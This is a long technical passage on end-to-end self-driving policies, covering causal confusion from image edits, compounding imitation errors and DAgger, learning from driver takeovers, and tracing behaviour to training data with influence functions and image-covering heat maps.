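Editing a real image can show whether a policy responds to a particular cue. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited images to test six published policies. Three, LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2, learned from the nuPlan recordings, and DiffusionDriveV2 also uses lidar. The other three, SimLingo, AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, build on vision-language models. SimLingo learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, so real images were new to it.

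The researchers chose nuScenes frames from Boston and Singapore with a pedestrian in or near the car's path. They made two edited versions of each frame. In one, software removed the pedestrian and filled the gap with plausible background. In the other, the researchers imitated night by darkening the image, weakening its colours and adding noise and a blue tint. They checked the edits with a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in all the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the darkened ones. Then they measured how far each edit moved the path planned for the next 2.5 seconds.

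| Policy | Planned distance relative to the human driver's | Effect of removing the pedestrian, relative to darkening | Change in planned speed after darkening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | +37% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | +12% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −8% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | +16% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | −0.3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | −2% |

Darkening the scene moved every policy's plan at least twice as far as removing the pedestrian did. A policy that responded to people and ignored lighting would have a ratio well above 1 in the middle column. Counting only the edits that the detector confirmed raised the ratios to between 0.30 and 0.64, still below 1. The three policies that planned to go faster in the dark also passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian.

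Yang and colleagues also tested whether the policies avoided pedestrians, using 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. Most of the recorded cars were stationary, so they ran each scene again with the speed input set to 4 and to 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went. With the pedestrian in view, the plan moved by at least half a metre and left at least half a metre more room in only 15 of those cases (1.9%).

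Collisions depended more on how far a policy planned to drive than on whether the pedestrian was visible. In the nuScenes frames at 8 metres per second, SimLingo's plans hit the pedestrian in 40.5% of cases with the pedestrian visible and 36.6% with the pedestrian removed. DiffusionDrive's rates were lower, at 7.6% and 9.2%, mainly because it planned only half the human distance.

These results partly carried over between cities. After studying the Boston frames, the researchers registered seven predictions about Singapore, and four held. One was that lighting would outweigh the pedestrian for every policy. The exact values changed too much to carry over.

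The study measured the effect of lighting but did not establish its cause. Drivers in the training pools may have gone faster at night because the roads were emptier, which would make darkness a cue for speed. Alternatively, the policies may have had too few dark images to learn from, or the darkening may have hidden detail they needed. DiffusionDriveV2 was the only policy that clearly slowed down, and the darkening did not change its lidar data. That fits the hidden-detail explanation, but one policy is too few to prove it.

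The comparison also favours the lighting edit, because darkening changes every pixel while removing a pedestrian changes only a small patch. A careful driver might also slow down at night, so a changed plan isn't always a mistake, but planning to go 37% faster is hard to justify. Yang and colleagues estimate that traces left by the removal edits account for 5 to 17% of the measured effect. The tests were also open-loop, so they can't show whether a policy would have braked a moment later, as the pedestrian came closer.

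Action copying may also have affected the results. If the recorded driver had already slowed for the pedestrian, the plan might barely change after the researchers removed the pedestrian from the image, because the low speed would still be a cue for caution. The artificial speed of 8 metres per second would instead be a cue not to brake, because recorded drivers who approached people at that speed often saw no need to brake. The study did not test this explanation.

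### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to remove the misleading input, and the results in *DriveMLP* suggest that this helps cloned planners. But the input may also be useful. A network that receives a single image and no motion data can't estimate how fast it is approaching the car ahead. If it receives several images instead, it can infer its own past motion from how the background shifts between them, so the misleading cue returns. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) addresses this with a mask that separates relevant features from the background. Separating them is easier when following one vehicle than at a junction, where almost anything might be relevant.

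Hawke and colleagues kept the motion data but added random noise to it about half the time during training, so that the network also had to use other information. Their car then stopped successfully behind another car in 81% of 36 attempts, compared with 65% of 40 attempts without motion data. The difference could be chance, and the car needed slightly more interventions on the rest of the route. De Haan and colleagues tried a related method, hiding inputs at random, which improved the score in UpNDown but lowered it in Pong.

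Developers can also train on edited clips, known as counterfactual data. A darkened clip can keep the driver's original path as its label, which teaches the network that lighting alone should not change the plan. Removing a pedestrian is harder. The driver may have slowed for that pedestrian, and the recording doesn't show what the driver would have done on an empty road, so someone has to supply a new path. The edits may also become cues, like the distortion in NVIDIA's simulator. If every image with a filled-in patch shows an empty road, the network may learn that a patch means it is safe to continue. Engineers can make this less likely by adding patches to images in which the car should still stop.

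Auxiliary perception tasks, such as labelling each pixel or estimating depth, train the network to represent the things that should influence its driving. In Hawke and colleagues' road tests, a policy whose perception network had first learned such tasks drove 222 metres between interventions, compared with 30 metres for one that learned from driving alone. However, a planner may not use what the perception network has learned. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports no correlation on the CausalDriveBench benchmark between how well driving models answered questions about causes and how accurately they planned paths.

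## How small errors grow once the system is driving

Even a planner that relies on the right cues makes small mistakes, and on the road each mistake changes what the car observes next. Suppose a car drifts 20 centimetres to the right of the path human drivers take. The kerb now appears slightly closer in the camera image than in most recordings, so the next steering command is a little less accurate, which makes the next image even less like the recordings. The recordings contain few examples of recovering from a large drift, because attentive drivers correct a drift while it is still small.

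Whether the drift matters depends on how the policy responds to it. If each decision multiplies the distance from the path by 1.05, and the car makes ten decisions a second, the 20 centimetres become 86 in three seconds. A car with 80 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane would then be over the line. If each decision multiplies the distance by 0.95 instead, the 20 centimetres shrink to 4 in the same time. After the first decision, the two cases differ by only 2 centimetres, which would barely show in an open-loop test.

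### A worst case for one minute

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how far such errors can compound. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive and ε the probability that the policy acts differently from the driver in the situations the driver met. If each decision carries a penalty of at most 1, the policy's total penalty exceeds the driver's by at most T²ε.

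In one minute at ten decisions a second, the system makes T = 600 decisions. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of errors is 600 × 0.0001, or 0.06, as long as one error doesn't make the next more likely. The bound is 600² × 0.0001, or 36.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square in the bound comes from. If every decision after the policy's first error is also wrong, a first error at decision t, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), leads to T − t + 1 errors in total. Over the minute, the expected number of errors is 17.7, about half the bound. The policy makes no errors in 94% of such minutes, and in the other 6% its decisions are wrong for half the minute on average.

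The bound therefore covers the worst case, in which the car never recovers from a mistake. A car that is slightly off course can usually return. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a tighter bound for that case. If an expert who took over after a mistake could keep the extra cost of that mistake below u, the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, that is 0.3 for the minute. But ε must now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into, which can't be measured from the recordings.

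Counting errors also works poorly for steering, because a steering angle almost never matches the driver's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for continuous actions such as steering, the error can grow exponentially with T, even in systems that naturally damp disturbances. Their result is also a worst case, and it applies to smooth policies that learn from demonstrations bunched closely together. Plain cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

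### Steady on the straight, lost in the turn

In simulation, errors grow much more on turns than on straight roads. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets. Six published models passed 36% of the turns on average, while replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100%. On one simulator, four of the seven models tested passed 87 to 91% of straight stretches but only 33 to 56% of turns. The models drifted on straight roads too, but mostly steered back.

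A planner's own driving can also affect its plans. When a planner named garage was placed at positions from the human drives, its planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3% of frames inside junctions. When garage drove through the junctions itself, the figure was 12%.

Small errors in direction caused the most failures. Rotating the car by 4° as it entered a junction made three models fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the rotation was towards one particular side. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. The rotation is the larger disturbance, because a car that holds a 4° error for ten metres ends up 70 centimetres off course. In a further test, rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°, prevented about half of the failures.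 Rotating the plans by the same amount in a random direction prevented almost none.

### Traffic that answered another driver

Other road users also react to a car's mistakes, and recordings can't show how, because the traffic in them responded to a different driver. Suppose the recorded driver set off promptly at a green light and the car behind followed. If the policy sets off two seconds later in a replay, the car behind will still move off as recorded and run into it. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) calls this the counterfactual problem. The paper comes from comma.ai, which develops the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot.

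Such collisions happened in *Lao Siji*, a second study from the group behind *LaWanle*. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a policy stop exactly where the human driver had and wait for exactly as long. This brought no measurable improvement, partly because replayed cars hit the policy's car from behind when it started late. Replay can also hide a policy's mistakes. If a recorded car slowed to let the original driver merge, it will also slow for the policy, however abruptly the policy cuts in.

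The human recordings have the same limitation. HUGSIM, one of the simulators in *LaWanle*, adds vehicles to many of its scenes. The replayed human drives scored 0.88 out of 1 in scenes without added vehicles and 0.15 in scenes with them, because a replayed driver cannot brake for a car that was not in the original recording.

### Corrections for the policy's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers train a policy on an expert's driving, then let it drive while they record the situations it gets into, including bad ones. For each situation, the expert supplies the action the policy should have taken. The engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain the policy on all of them and repeat the process. After a few rounds, the data include examples of how to return from 20 centimetres off course, because the policy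 has drifted that far while driving.

In driving, the expert that supplies corrections is often software. Goff and colleagues used a model that is given the human driver's position a few seconds in the future and plans a path to it from wherever the policy has strayed. They compared a cloned policy with two that learned from these corrections, one in a simulator that warps recorded images to new viewpoints and the other in a "world model", a network that generates the video.

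| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed | Average error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Corrections, warped images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Corrections, world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy that matched the recordings best was the worst driver. The other two went on to steer real cars for openpilot users.

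*Lao Siji* and *LaWanle* used DAgger to teach a later openpilot model to turn at junctions, which it was not designed to do. The expert was a program that used map data to calculate a smooth path back to the human driver's line. Training on human recordings raised the share of turns passed in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, from 19% to 51%, and training on the policy's own drives raised it to 76%. Without the examples from the policy's own drives, the share was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on each of the three simulators.

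The corrections covered steering but never slowing down. They did include speeding up where the policy lagged with nothing in the way, partly because the benchmark penalises slow driving. However much the steering improved, about 15 of the 433 scenes still had an at-fault front collision. Across three training runs, the policy was ahead of the human driver in 31 of the 35 collisions where the human's timing was known, typically by two seconds. The researchers suspect that the speed rules contributed, but did not test this separately.

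### Pushing the car off course on purpose

An easier remedy is to shift the car's position in the training data so that examples start off course. In the Waymo study *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) altered recorded human driving to create situations the drivers had avoided, such as collisions and leaving the road. They added penalties for these outcomes to the imitation loss, and the resulting policy drove a real car. The method also spreads the demonstrations around the expert's path, and Simchowitz and colleagues found that cloning works under that condition.

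Training on displaced views still helps when the policy also trains on its own drives. The training data in *Lao Siji* included 70,000 recorded frames rendered as if the car were up to a metre to the side or turned by a few degrees. Removing these frames but keeping all the policy's own drives lowered the final score from 0.907 to about 0.84.

*LaWanle* added more displacement at junctions by pushing an already trained policy off its line in turns and teaching it to return. The retrained policy recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, while a policy trained for just as long without the new examples recovered from 14. But the retrained policy passed no more ordinary turns on any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower, which the researchers had not intended.

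Gao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the navigation route, which the policy receives as an input. When they shifted the route sideways by 1.75 metres, the policy's plan moved about 67 centimetres, twice as far as the comparison policy's. The original policy had driven 12 turns cleanly on Odyssey, a simulator whose routes can lie metres away from the lane at corners. The retrained policy drove only two of them cleanly with those routes, but 11 with accurate ones. It probably relied on the route because the route in the new examples always led back to the right lane, which made it an easier cue than the road in the image. Training with randomly shifted routes reduced this reliance, but the policy still turned no better than one trained for equally long on the old data.

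### Rewards and the simulators that give them

Reinforcement learning, as in TerraZero's self-play, uses rewards instead of an expert's corrections. In *DriveMLP*, a policy trained this way outperformed a cloned one within 20 million steps. When random noise was added to its commands, its driving also deteriorated less than Diffusion Planner's, even though Diffusion Planner's training included disturbed examples. However, the policy's driving score on validation scenes levelled off at about 50 million steps, while its training reward kept rising until about 80 million.

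A rising reward doesn't guarantee better driving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to the method, defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of doing the intended task. It gives the example of a drone that earns rewards for giving users signal coverage and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low.

The AlpaSim score in *Lao Siji* could cause similar trouble because it does not depend on whether the car obeys traffic lights. The score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from its route, and otherwise it depends on progress. A policy that learned from this score alone would gain nothing by stopping at a red light on an empty road, and might lose points for lack of progress. Engineers can add a penalty for running red lights if they anticipate the problem.

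Any policy trained in simulation, with or without rewards, can learn the wrong behaviour from the simulator's flaws. Goff and colleagues found that their policy used the distortions in warped images as a cue, as NVIDIA's PilotNet network had. They added noise to the image network's output to limit how much information it could pass on, so that less of this detail reached the part of the policy that steers. Their world model does not warp images, but when they commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the generated video showed a smaller one.

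The software that turns a plan into motion can also behave strangely. AlpaSim's controller is designed to reach each planned position on time, with no penalty for steering. When a plan in *Lao Siji* required harder braking than the car was capable of, the controller steered instead, and the car spun. This happened in 32 of the 433 scenes until the researchers added a layer of speed rules between the policy and the controller.

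### Takeovers as training data

Cars with a supervising driver produce corrections on real roads. When the driver takes over, the car can save the moments before and after, which show a situation the system got into and how the driver got out of it. This resembles DAgger, except that the driver decides which situations to correct.

Takeovers are a selected sample. Suppose a system passes parked vans 1,000 times and drivers take over 40 times. If the developer keeps all 40 takeovers and 1% of the other passes, takeovers make up about 80% of the van clips, compared with 4% of the passes on the road. A network that copies these clips may become far too hesitant around vans. Mistakes that drivers didn't notice remain among the other passes, labelled as normal driving. Some takeovers have nothing to do with the policy and others have no apparent reason, and *DRARL* (2025) describes a method for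 filtering out both kinds.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected 11,162 takeover recordings from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. If a recorded path starts just before a takeover, it contains the system's own driving followed by the driver's correction, so a network that imitates it learns to make the mistake first and correct it late. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres during a two-second delay.

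Ren and colleagues therefore created alternative paths for the six seconds before each takeover. They moved the driver's correction forward by up to 2.5 seconds and added variations on the system's own plans, in case the takeover had been unnecessary. A second network scored the alternatives, and the best one replaced the recorded path if its score was clearly higher. The researchers then retrained the planner and tested it in 587 reconstructed scenes:

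| Training | All scenes | Another car cuts in | Unprotected left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70.9% | 86.9% | 42.6% |
| Copying the takeovers | 75.3% | 84.9% | 63.8% |
| Using the revised paths | 81.6% | 92.7% | 72.3% |

Training the planner to copy the takeovers greatly improved left turns, but the success rate when another car cut in fell by two percentage points. Training on the revised paths improved both, although the surrounding traffic in these tests was a replay and could not react to the car. The scoring network replaced about a third of the recorded paths before takeovers. In those cases, the planner learned from a path that another network had chosen and no driver had taken.

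## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

Suppose that after an update trained on thousands of takeover clips, a car stops behind parked vans it used to pass. Its engineers want to know which clips caused the change, meaning how the manoeuvre would differ if they removed certain clips from the training data and retrained the model in the same way. Researchers call trying to answer such questions training data attribution.

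To get a definite answer, the engineers have to describe the behaviour as a number f, such as the planned speed beside a particular van. Let D be the pool, S the clips in question and θ(D) the parameters that training on D produces. The effect of removing S is then

f(θ(D without S)) − f(θ(D))

A complete record of the clips doesn't contain this number, because every clip adjusts the same parameters and each training step starts from the result of the one before. The engineers could search the record for clips that look like the van scene, but some of those clips may have had no effect, and the search could miss clips that look quite different but had a large effect.

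Retraining without S tests its effect directly, and is the standard for judging any estimate that needs less computation. But testing each clip in a pool of 10 million would take 10 million training runs, and one run per clip wouldn't be enough, because the random seed alone can change how a policy drives. Suppose the speed beside the van varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 km/h, and removing S lowers it by 0.5 km/h on average. The engineers would need about 32 runs with S and 32 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

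### An estimate without retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical tool to estimate the effect of removing one example without retraining. For a clip z, the formula is

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry shows how fast the clip's loss would rise if that parameter increased. ∇f(θ) is the same kind of list for the behaviour. The Hessian, H, is a table of how sharply the average loss over the whole pool curves as the parameters change. Where it curves sharply, changing the parameters quickly raises the loss on the other clips, and multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the estimated effect accordingly. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which is opposite to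 the gradient.

The result is the rate at which f would change if clip z counted slightly more. Removing one of n clips lowers its weight by 1/n, so the estimated change in f is the influence multiplied by −1/n. If f is a speed and the influence is positive, removing the clip should slow the car.

The influence of a clip can be worked out by hand for a model with a single parameter, θ, the speed at which the car crosses the line at a stop sign. In nine of the ten training clips the driver stopped, which is recorded as 0 km/h, and in the tenth the driver rolled across at 10 km/h. With squared error, the model learns the mean, 1 km/h. The tenth clip's loss is (θ − 10)², so its gradient at θ = 1 is 2 × (1 − 10) = −18, and the Hessian of the average loss is 2. The clip's influence is therefore 18/2 = 9, and the estimated effect of removing it is −9/10, or −0.9 km/h. Retraining on the other nine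 clips gives a speed of 0 km/h, so the true change is −1.0 km/h.

The estimate is too small because the Hessian still includes the curvature contributed by the removed clips. In this model, removing a given share of the clips makes the estimate too small by the same share. The error is negligible for one clip in 10 million, but for a source that makes up 40% of the pool, the formula gives only 60% of the true change.

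The same approach can estimate the effect of changing a label, for example if annotators had boxed the distant cyclists they skipped in a clip. An engineer subtracts the clip's influence with its old label from its influence with the new one.

Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining. For a simple classifier trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the actual changes for the 500 most influential images. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86, although in that test they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

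Koh and Liang also found influence functions more accurate than a search for similar examples. In a network that distinguished dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs. In another experiment, they trained a model on about 20,000 hospital patients, including only four children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital within a month. The model made wrong predictions about many other children. When Koh and Liang traced one of these mistakes, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. A driving engineer would like to trace a mistake to a few unrepresentative clips in the same way, but the hospital model was linear and had only 127 inputs.

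### What driving does to the estimate

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. *TUCO* (2026), which uses influence functions to choose simulated demonstrations for robots, lists somewhat weaker conditions, namely that the losses are twice differentiable and H is invertible. A large network's loss has many valleys, and H often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant to H to stabilise the calculation. The estimate then describes a small shift within the current valley, while retraining from scratch may end in another. Changing the seed may also lead to another valley, where the same clip has a different effect.

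Near-duplicate clips can hide each other's influence. Suppose one parameter matters only on snow-covered streets, and the pool contains two almost identical clips of such a street. In both, the car drives at 10 km/h. Training sets the parameter to give that speed, so each clip's loss, gradient and estimated influence are zero. That estimate is correct for each clip alone, because removing one leaves the other. If both are removed, however, nothing in the pool determines the car's speed on snow. A fleet that passes the same junctions every day records many near-duplicates.

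Adding up the effects of single clips may not give the effect of a group. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of removing a whole subpopulation, such as one hospital's patients, and a driving engineer faces the same problem with one city's recordings. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can change the parameters so much that the standard formula becomes inaccurate. Their second-order correction brought the estimates closer to the true values, but they showed this for linear models.

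Driving systems also go through several stages of training, each with its own loss. When the network in the car has learned from a teacher's outputs, its loss contains no term for the clips that trained the teacher, so the formula cannot directly connect the network to those clips. Reinforcement learning is also hard to trace because a policy's earlier updates determine which situations it trains on next. *D'BEAST* (2026) addresses part of this problem by replaying a fixed training log exactly, with one update removed, or with only the penalty removed from that update. This requires the developer to keep a log of the training as well as the clips.

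Finally, engineers usually care about the outcome of a whole drive. A collision either happens or doesn't, and it depends partly on other road users, so there is no gradient ∇f to put into the formula.

### Scoring demonstrations by success and failure

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, found a way round this last problem for robot arms. Their policies assign probabilities to actions, so making the actions in successful attempts more likely should raise the success rate. They train a policy by behaviour cloning, let it attempt a task 25 to 100 times and give each attempt a result R of 1 for success or −1 for failure. With the influence formula, they then estimate how much each demonstration raised the probability of every action the policy took. A demonstration's score is

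score = average over attempts of (R / T) · (sum of its influences on the actions taken)

where T is the number of steps in an attempt. Suppose, leaving out T, that a demonstration has a total influence of 3 on the actions in one successful attempt and 5 on those in one failed attempt. Its score is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so removing it should help.

When an attempt fails, the method lowers the score of the demonstrations that made each of its actions more likely, so it works without identifying which action caused the failure. Over enough attempts, the effect of the harmless actions should average out. The rankings settled after 25 to 50 attempts on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Driving would probably require far more attempts, because crashes are rare and a ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second contains 6,000 actions, nearly all of them harmless even if the drive ends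 in a crash.

The researchers checked their scores by retraining policies on the selected demonstrations, about 500 policies in the simulated experiments alone. They did not remove demonstrations one at a time to compare the predicted change with the actual change. The datasets had 120 to 300 demonstrations per task.

In one task, which involved causal confusion, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if the book stood alone and vertically if another lay on top. Against a white background, 60 of the 80 demonstrations showed a horizontal pull, and the policy often pulled horizontally there even with a second book on top. It succeeded in 44% of attempts overall, and in 84% after the researchers used their scores to filter out half of the demonstrations and retrained it. A competing method, based on differences between successful and failed attempts, appeared to identify the second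 book as the cause instead of the background.

Agia and colleagues also tested a form of similarity search, which ranked demonstrations by how closely they resembled successful attempts. It did consistently worse than the influence scores on the simulated tasks, which is good evidence that the scores capture more than resemblance, at least with a few hundred demonstrations. Calculating the influence scores took about as much computing as training the policy. To save effort, the researchers used a single trained network, though they expect averaging over several to be more accurate.

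Some of the datasets were highly redundant. On one simulated task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, but on another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. The method adds up the scores of individual demonstrations, so it ignores interactions between them.

### Finding planted faults

A success rate treats every failure alike, but a safety engineer may want to know why a system came close to a particular limit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, adapted influence functions to control systems with such limits, for example a maximum temperature. They calculate three scores for each demonstration and average them after putting them on the same scale:

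- The safety score replaces prediction error with a penalty that rises as the system approaches or crosses a limit.
- The trajectory score keeps prediction error but gives each later step 0.99 times the weight of the one before.
- The propagated score multiplies those weights by how much a small disturbance at the start would have grown by that step.

If a disturbance grows by 5% a step, for instance, the twentieth step after the start has 2.2 times the weight of the first in the propagated score. If it shrinks by 5% a step, the twentieth step has 0.3 times the weight of the first. Calculating these weights requires equations for how the system moves. Engineers have good equations for a car, but not for a cyclist who reacts to it.

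The experiments used six small simulated systems, including a pole balanced on a cart, a quadrotor drone, a building's heating and a chemical reactor. Each controller was a two-layer network trained on 100 demonstrations. The researchers made 5 to 20% of the demonstrations faulty and measured the probability that a faulty one scored higher than a good one. Guessing would give 0.5. For the heating system with 10% faults, this probability was 0.92 with the combined score and 0.50 with a standard influence function. For a pendulum, the combined score gave a perfect 1.0 at 10% faults but only 0.53 at 15%. The drone's results varied widely between the three random seeds.

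The paper reports that the new method beat the standard one in 18 of 24 combinations of system and fault rate, although its table of scores shows 20. However, the standard method was a weak baseline, since it did worse than random scores in 11 of the 24.

Li and colleagues also retrained controllers after removing the 30% of demonstrations with the most suspicious scores. When 20 of the 100 demonstrations were faulty, this removed 12 to 20 of the faulty ones, depending on the system, while random removal would catch about six. In the examples they plot, the pole, drone and reactor then behaved much more as they did under the expert's control. However, Li and colleagues did not compare the size of the predicted changes with the real ones or test a similarity search. Planted faults may also be easier to find than the clips that cause trouble in a pool of driving data, many of which show good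 driving that is wrong only for another city or camera.

### Two hundred thousand synthetic drives

*PAD* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests and the only one on driving. It estimates how useful each of 208,413 synthetic drives would be to a planner trained on real ones.

They first train the planner on real drives alone and test it on 4,000 other real scenes, using the extended NAVSIM score. They convert the score for each scene j to Aⱼ, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The influence formula then gives gᵢⱼ, the estimated reduction in the planner's error on scene j if synthetic drive i had slightly more weight. The value of drive i is

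value = Σⱼ Aⱼ · gᵢⱼ

To reduce the computation, the method uses only the part of the network that produces the path. The values therefore leave out any effect a drive has through the earlier layers that process the images. The method also compresses each gradient to 2,048 numbers and replaces the Hessian with an approximation. It then adds the drives with the highest values to the real data and retrains the whole planner.

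Aⱼ is negative for a scene that the planner handles badly. Oddly, this means that a synthetic drive loses value if it would bring the planner closer to the human driver's path in that scene. Suppose a drive reduces the error by 2 units in a scene with A = 1 and by 3 units in a scene with A = −1. Its value is 2 − 3 = −1, even though it helps in both. Agia and colleagues also use negative weights, but they apply them to actions that the policy itself took in failed attempts, and it makes sense to discourage those. Xu and colleagues argue that their weights cancel out whatever the scenes have in common and leave what distinguishes good performance from bad. Even so, a high value doesn't mean that a drive would correct any particular mistake.

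To check the values, the researchers sorted the synthetic drives into five equal groups of about 42,000, removed one group at a time and retrained a planner called DiffusionDrive. The planner scored 84.31 with all the drives included.

| Group removed | Change in score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest values | +0.70 | +0.24 to +1.16 |
| Second lowest | +1.41 | +0.97 to +1.85 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.52 to +0.42 |
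| Second highest | −0.40 | −0.86 to +0.07 |
| Highest values | −1.30 | −1.76 to −0.86 |

The values mostly predicted the direction of the change but not its size, since removing the second-lowest group helped twice as much as removing the lowest. Five of the 120 possible orders of the five groups match the prediction at least this well, so a match this good would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The ranges in the table do not include variation between random seeds, because the researchers used only one.

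The total score also doesn't show how the driving changed. Most of the loss from removing the most valuable group came from one comfort measure, which fell by 15 points. The score for avoiding collisions fell by only 0.15, and the score for staying on the drivable surface rose by 0.35. In 411 scenes, the planner's score dropped by more than 50 points. Removing either of the two least valuable groups improved the average but still caused between 310 and 418 drops of that size.

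The method worked well for choosing data. With the quarter of the synthetic drives it rated most valuable, DiffusionDrive scored 88.3 on ordinary scenes, compared with 85.7 for a random quarter and 85.5 for the full set. On difficult scenes, the scores were 32.9, 29.2 and 31.3, in the same order. Xu and colleagues did not test a plain similarity search. The nearest comparison is AutoScale, which selects data partly by similarity. It brought the same planner to 85.9 on ordinary scenes and 33.5 on difficult ones, with about twice as many synthetic scenes. The experiments are only loosely comparable, but selecting by influence had no clear advantage on the difficult scenes.

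The researchers calculated the values separately for three planners, and the results barely agreed. Correlations between planners ranged from 0.03 to 0.11. For any two planners, about 15% of the drives in the top quarter for at least one were in the top quarter for both. Picking the two quarters at random would give 14%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a drive's value depends on which planner learns from it. The values of individual drives may instead be mostly noise, which would average out in groups of 42,000. Training the same planner with a second seed and recalculating the values would help separate the two explanations, but the study did not include this test. In the robot-arm experiments, by contrast, demonstrations selected for a small policy also improved a much larger one. The pool they were selected from included clumsy or unreliable ways of doing the task, which would harm almost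 any policy.

### What an engineer with a fleet's recordings can find out

An engineer with tens of millions of clips could probably calculate influence scores using about as much compute as another training run. The engineer could use the scores to shortlist suspect groups, such as one city's night drives or one batch of automatic labels. Retraining without each group, with several seeds, would then show whether that group affected the behaviour. *D'BEAST* cites earlier work that used retraining, rather than influence estimates, to trace a trained agent's decisions to clusters of recorded trajectories. None of this evidence would support a claim that one particular clip made the car brake.

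A change in behaviour between two versions of a system is easier to trace if the developer has kept the old version and its data. Suppose the car began stopping behind vans after an update that added 16 batches of clips and changed nothing else. The engineers could retrain with only half of the new batches, see whether the problem remained, and repeat the process on whichever half contained the cause. If a single batch is responsible, they will find it in four rounds. If two batches contain near-duplicates of the same misleading clips, removing either one may change nothing, and the search can fail.

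The engineers also have to choose the right behaviour to trace. In the earlier example of a car that braked for shadows, source C's unlabelled cyclists had changed the scores of cyclists, not shadows. Measuring each clip's influence on the shadow's score would therefore not identify source C, and neither would searching for clips with similar shadows. The engineers would have to measure influence on the cyclists' scores, so they would already need to suspect that the braking was related to cyclists.

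## Explaining a decision from the network itself

To trace a needless stop to training data, engineers first need some idea of what the network was responding to. They can replay the moment and test which part of the camera images changed the plan, or what information the network's internal features contain. If the model also outputs written reasoning, they can test whether the plan depended on it.

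Different ways of explaining the same decision can give different answers. Suppose a car stops beside a wall. Covering parts of the image shows that the plan depends on a shadow on the wall, and the network's internal features resemble those for a pedestrian, but the model's written explanation is that it stopped for a red light. An engineer with only the text would look for a fault in how the system handles traffic lights. Even with all three results, the engineer would not know which training clips led the network to treat the shadow as a person, because replaying the decision uses only the finished parameters.

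### Covering parts of the image

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much the plan depends on it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, make such maps for planners that use six cameras. They divide the images into small patches and give a set of patches S the score

score(S) = a · (distance the path moves without S) − b · (distance the path moves with only S)

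where a and b are weights. Suppose both are 1. If covering a stopped van moves the path by 1.5 metres, and covering everything except the van moves it by 0.5 metres, the van scores 1. If covering a patch of sky changes nothing, but the path moves by 4 metres when the sky is all the planner has, the sky scores −4. The method adds whichever group of neighbouring patches raises the score most, repeats this, and then ranks the patches within each group.

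Maps made by covering parts of an image can mislead. If two traffic lights show the same red, covering either one may not change the planner's output, so each can look unnecessary. The planner also never trained on partly covered images, so it may be responding partly to the covering itself. Replacing the covered area with a plausible background reduces this problem. A bright patch over a van also doesn't show whether the planner was following the van or going round it.

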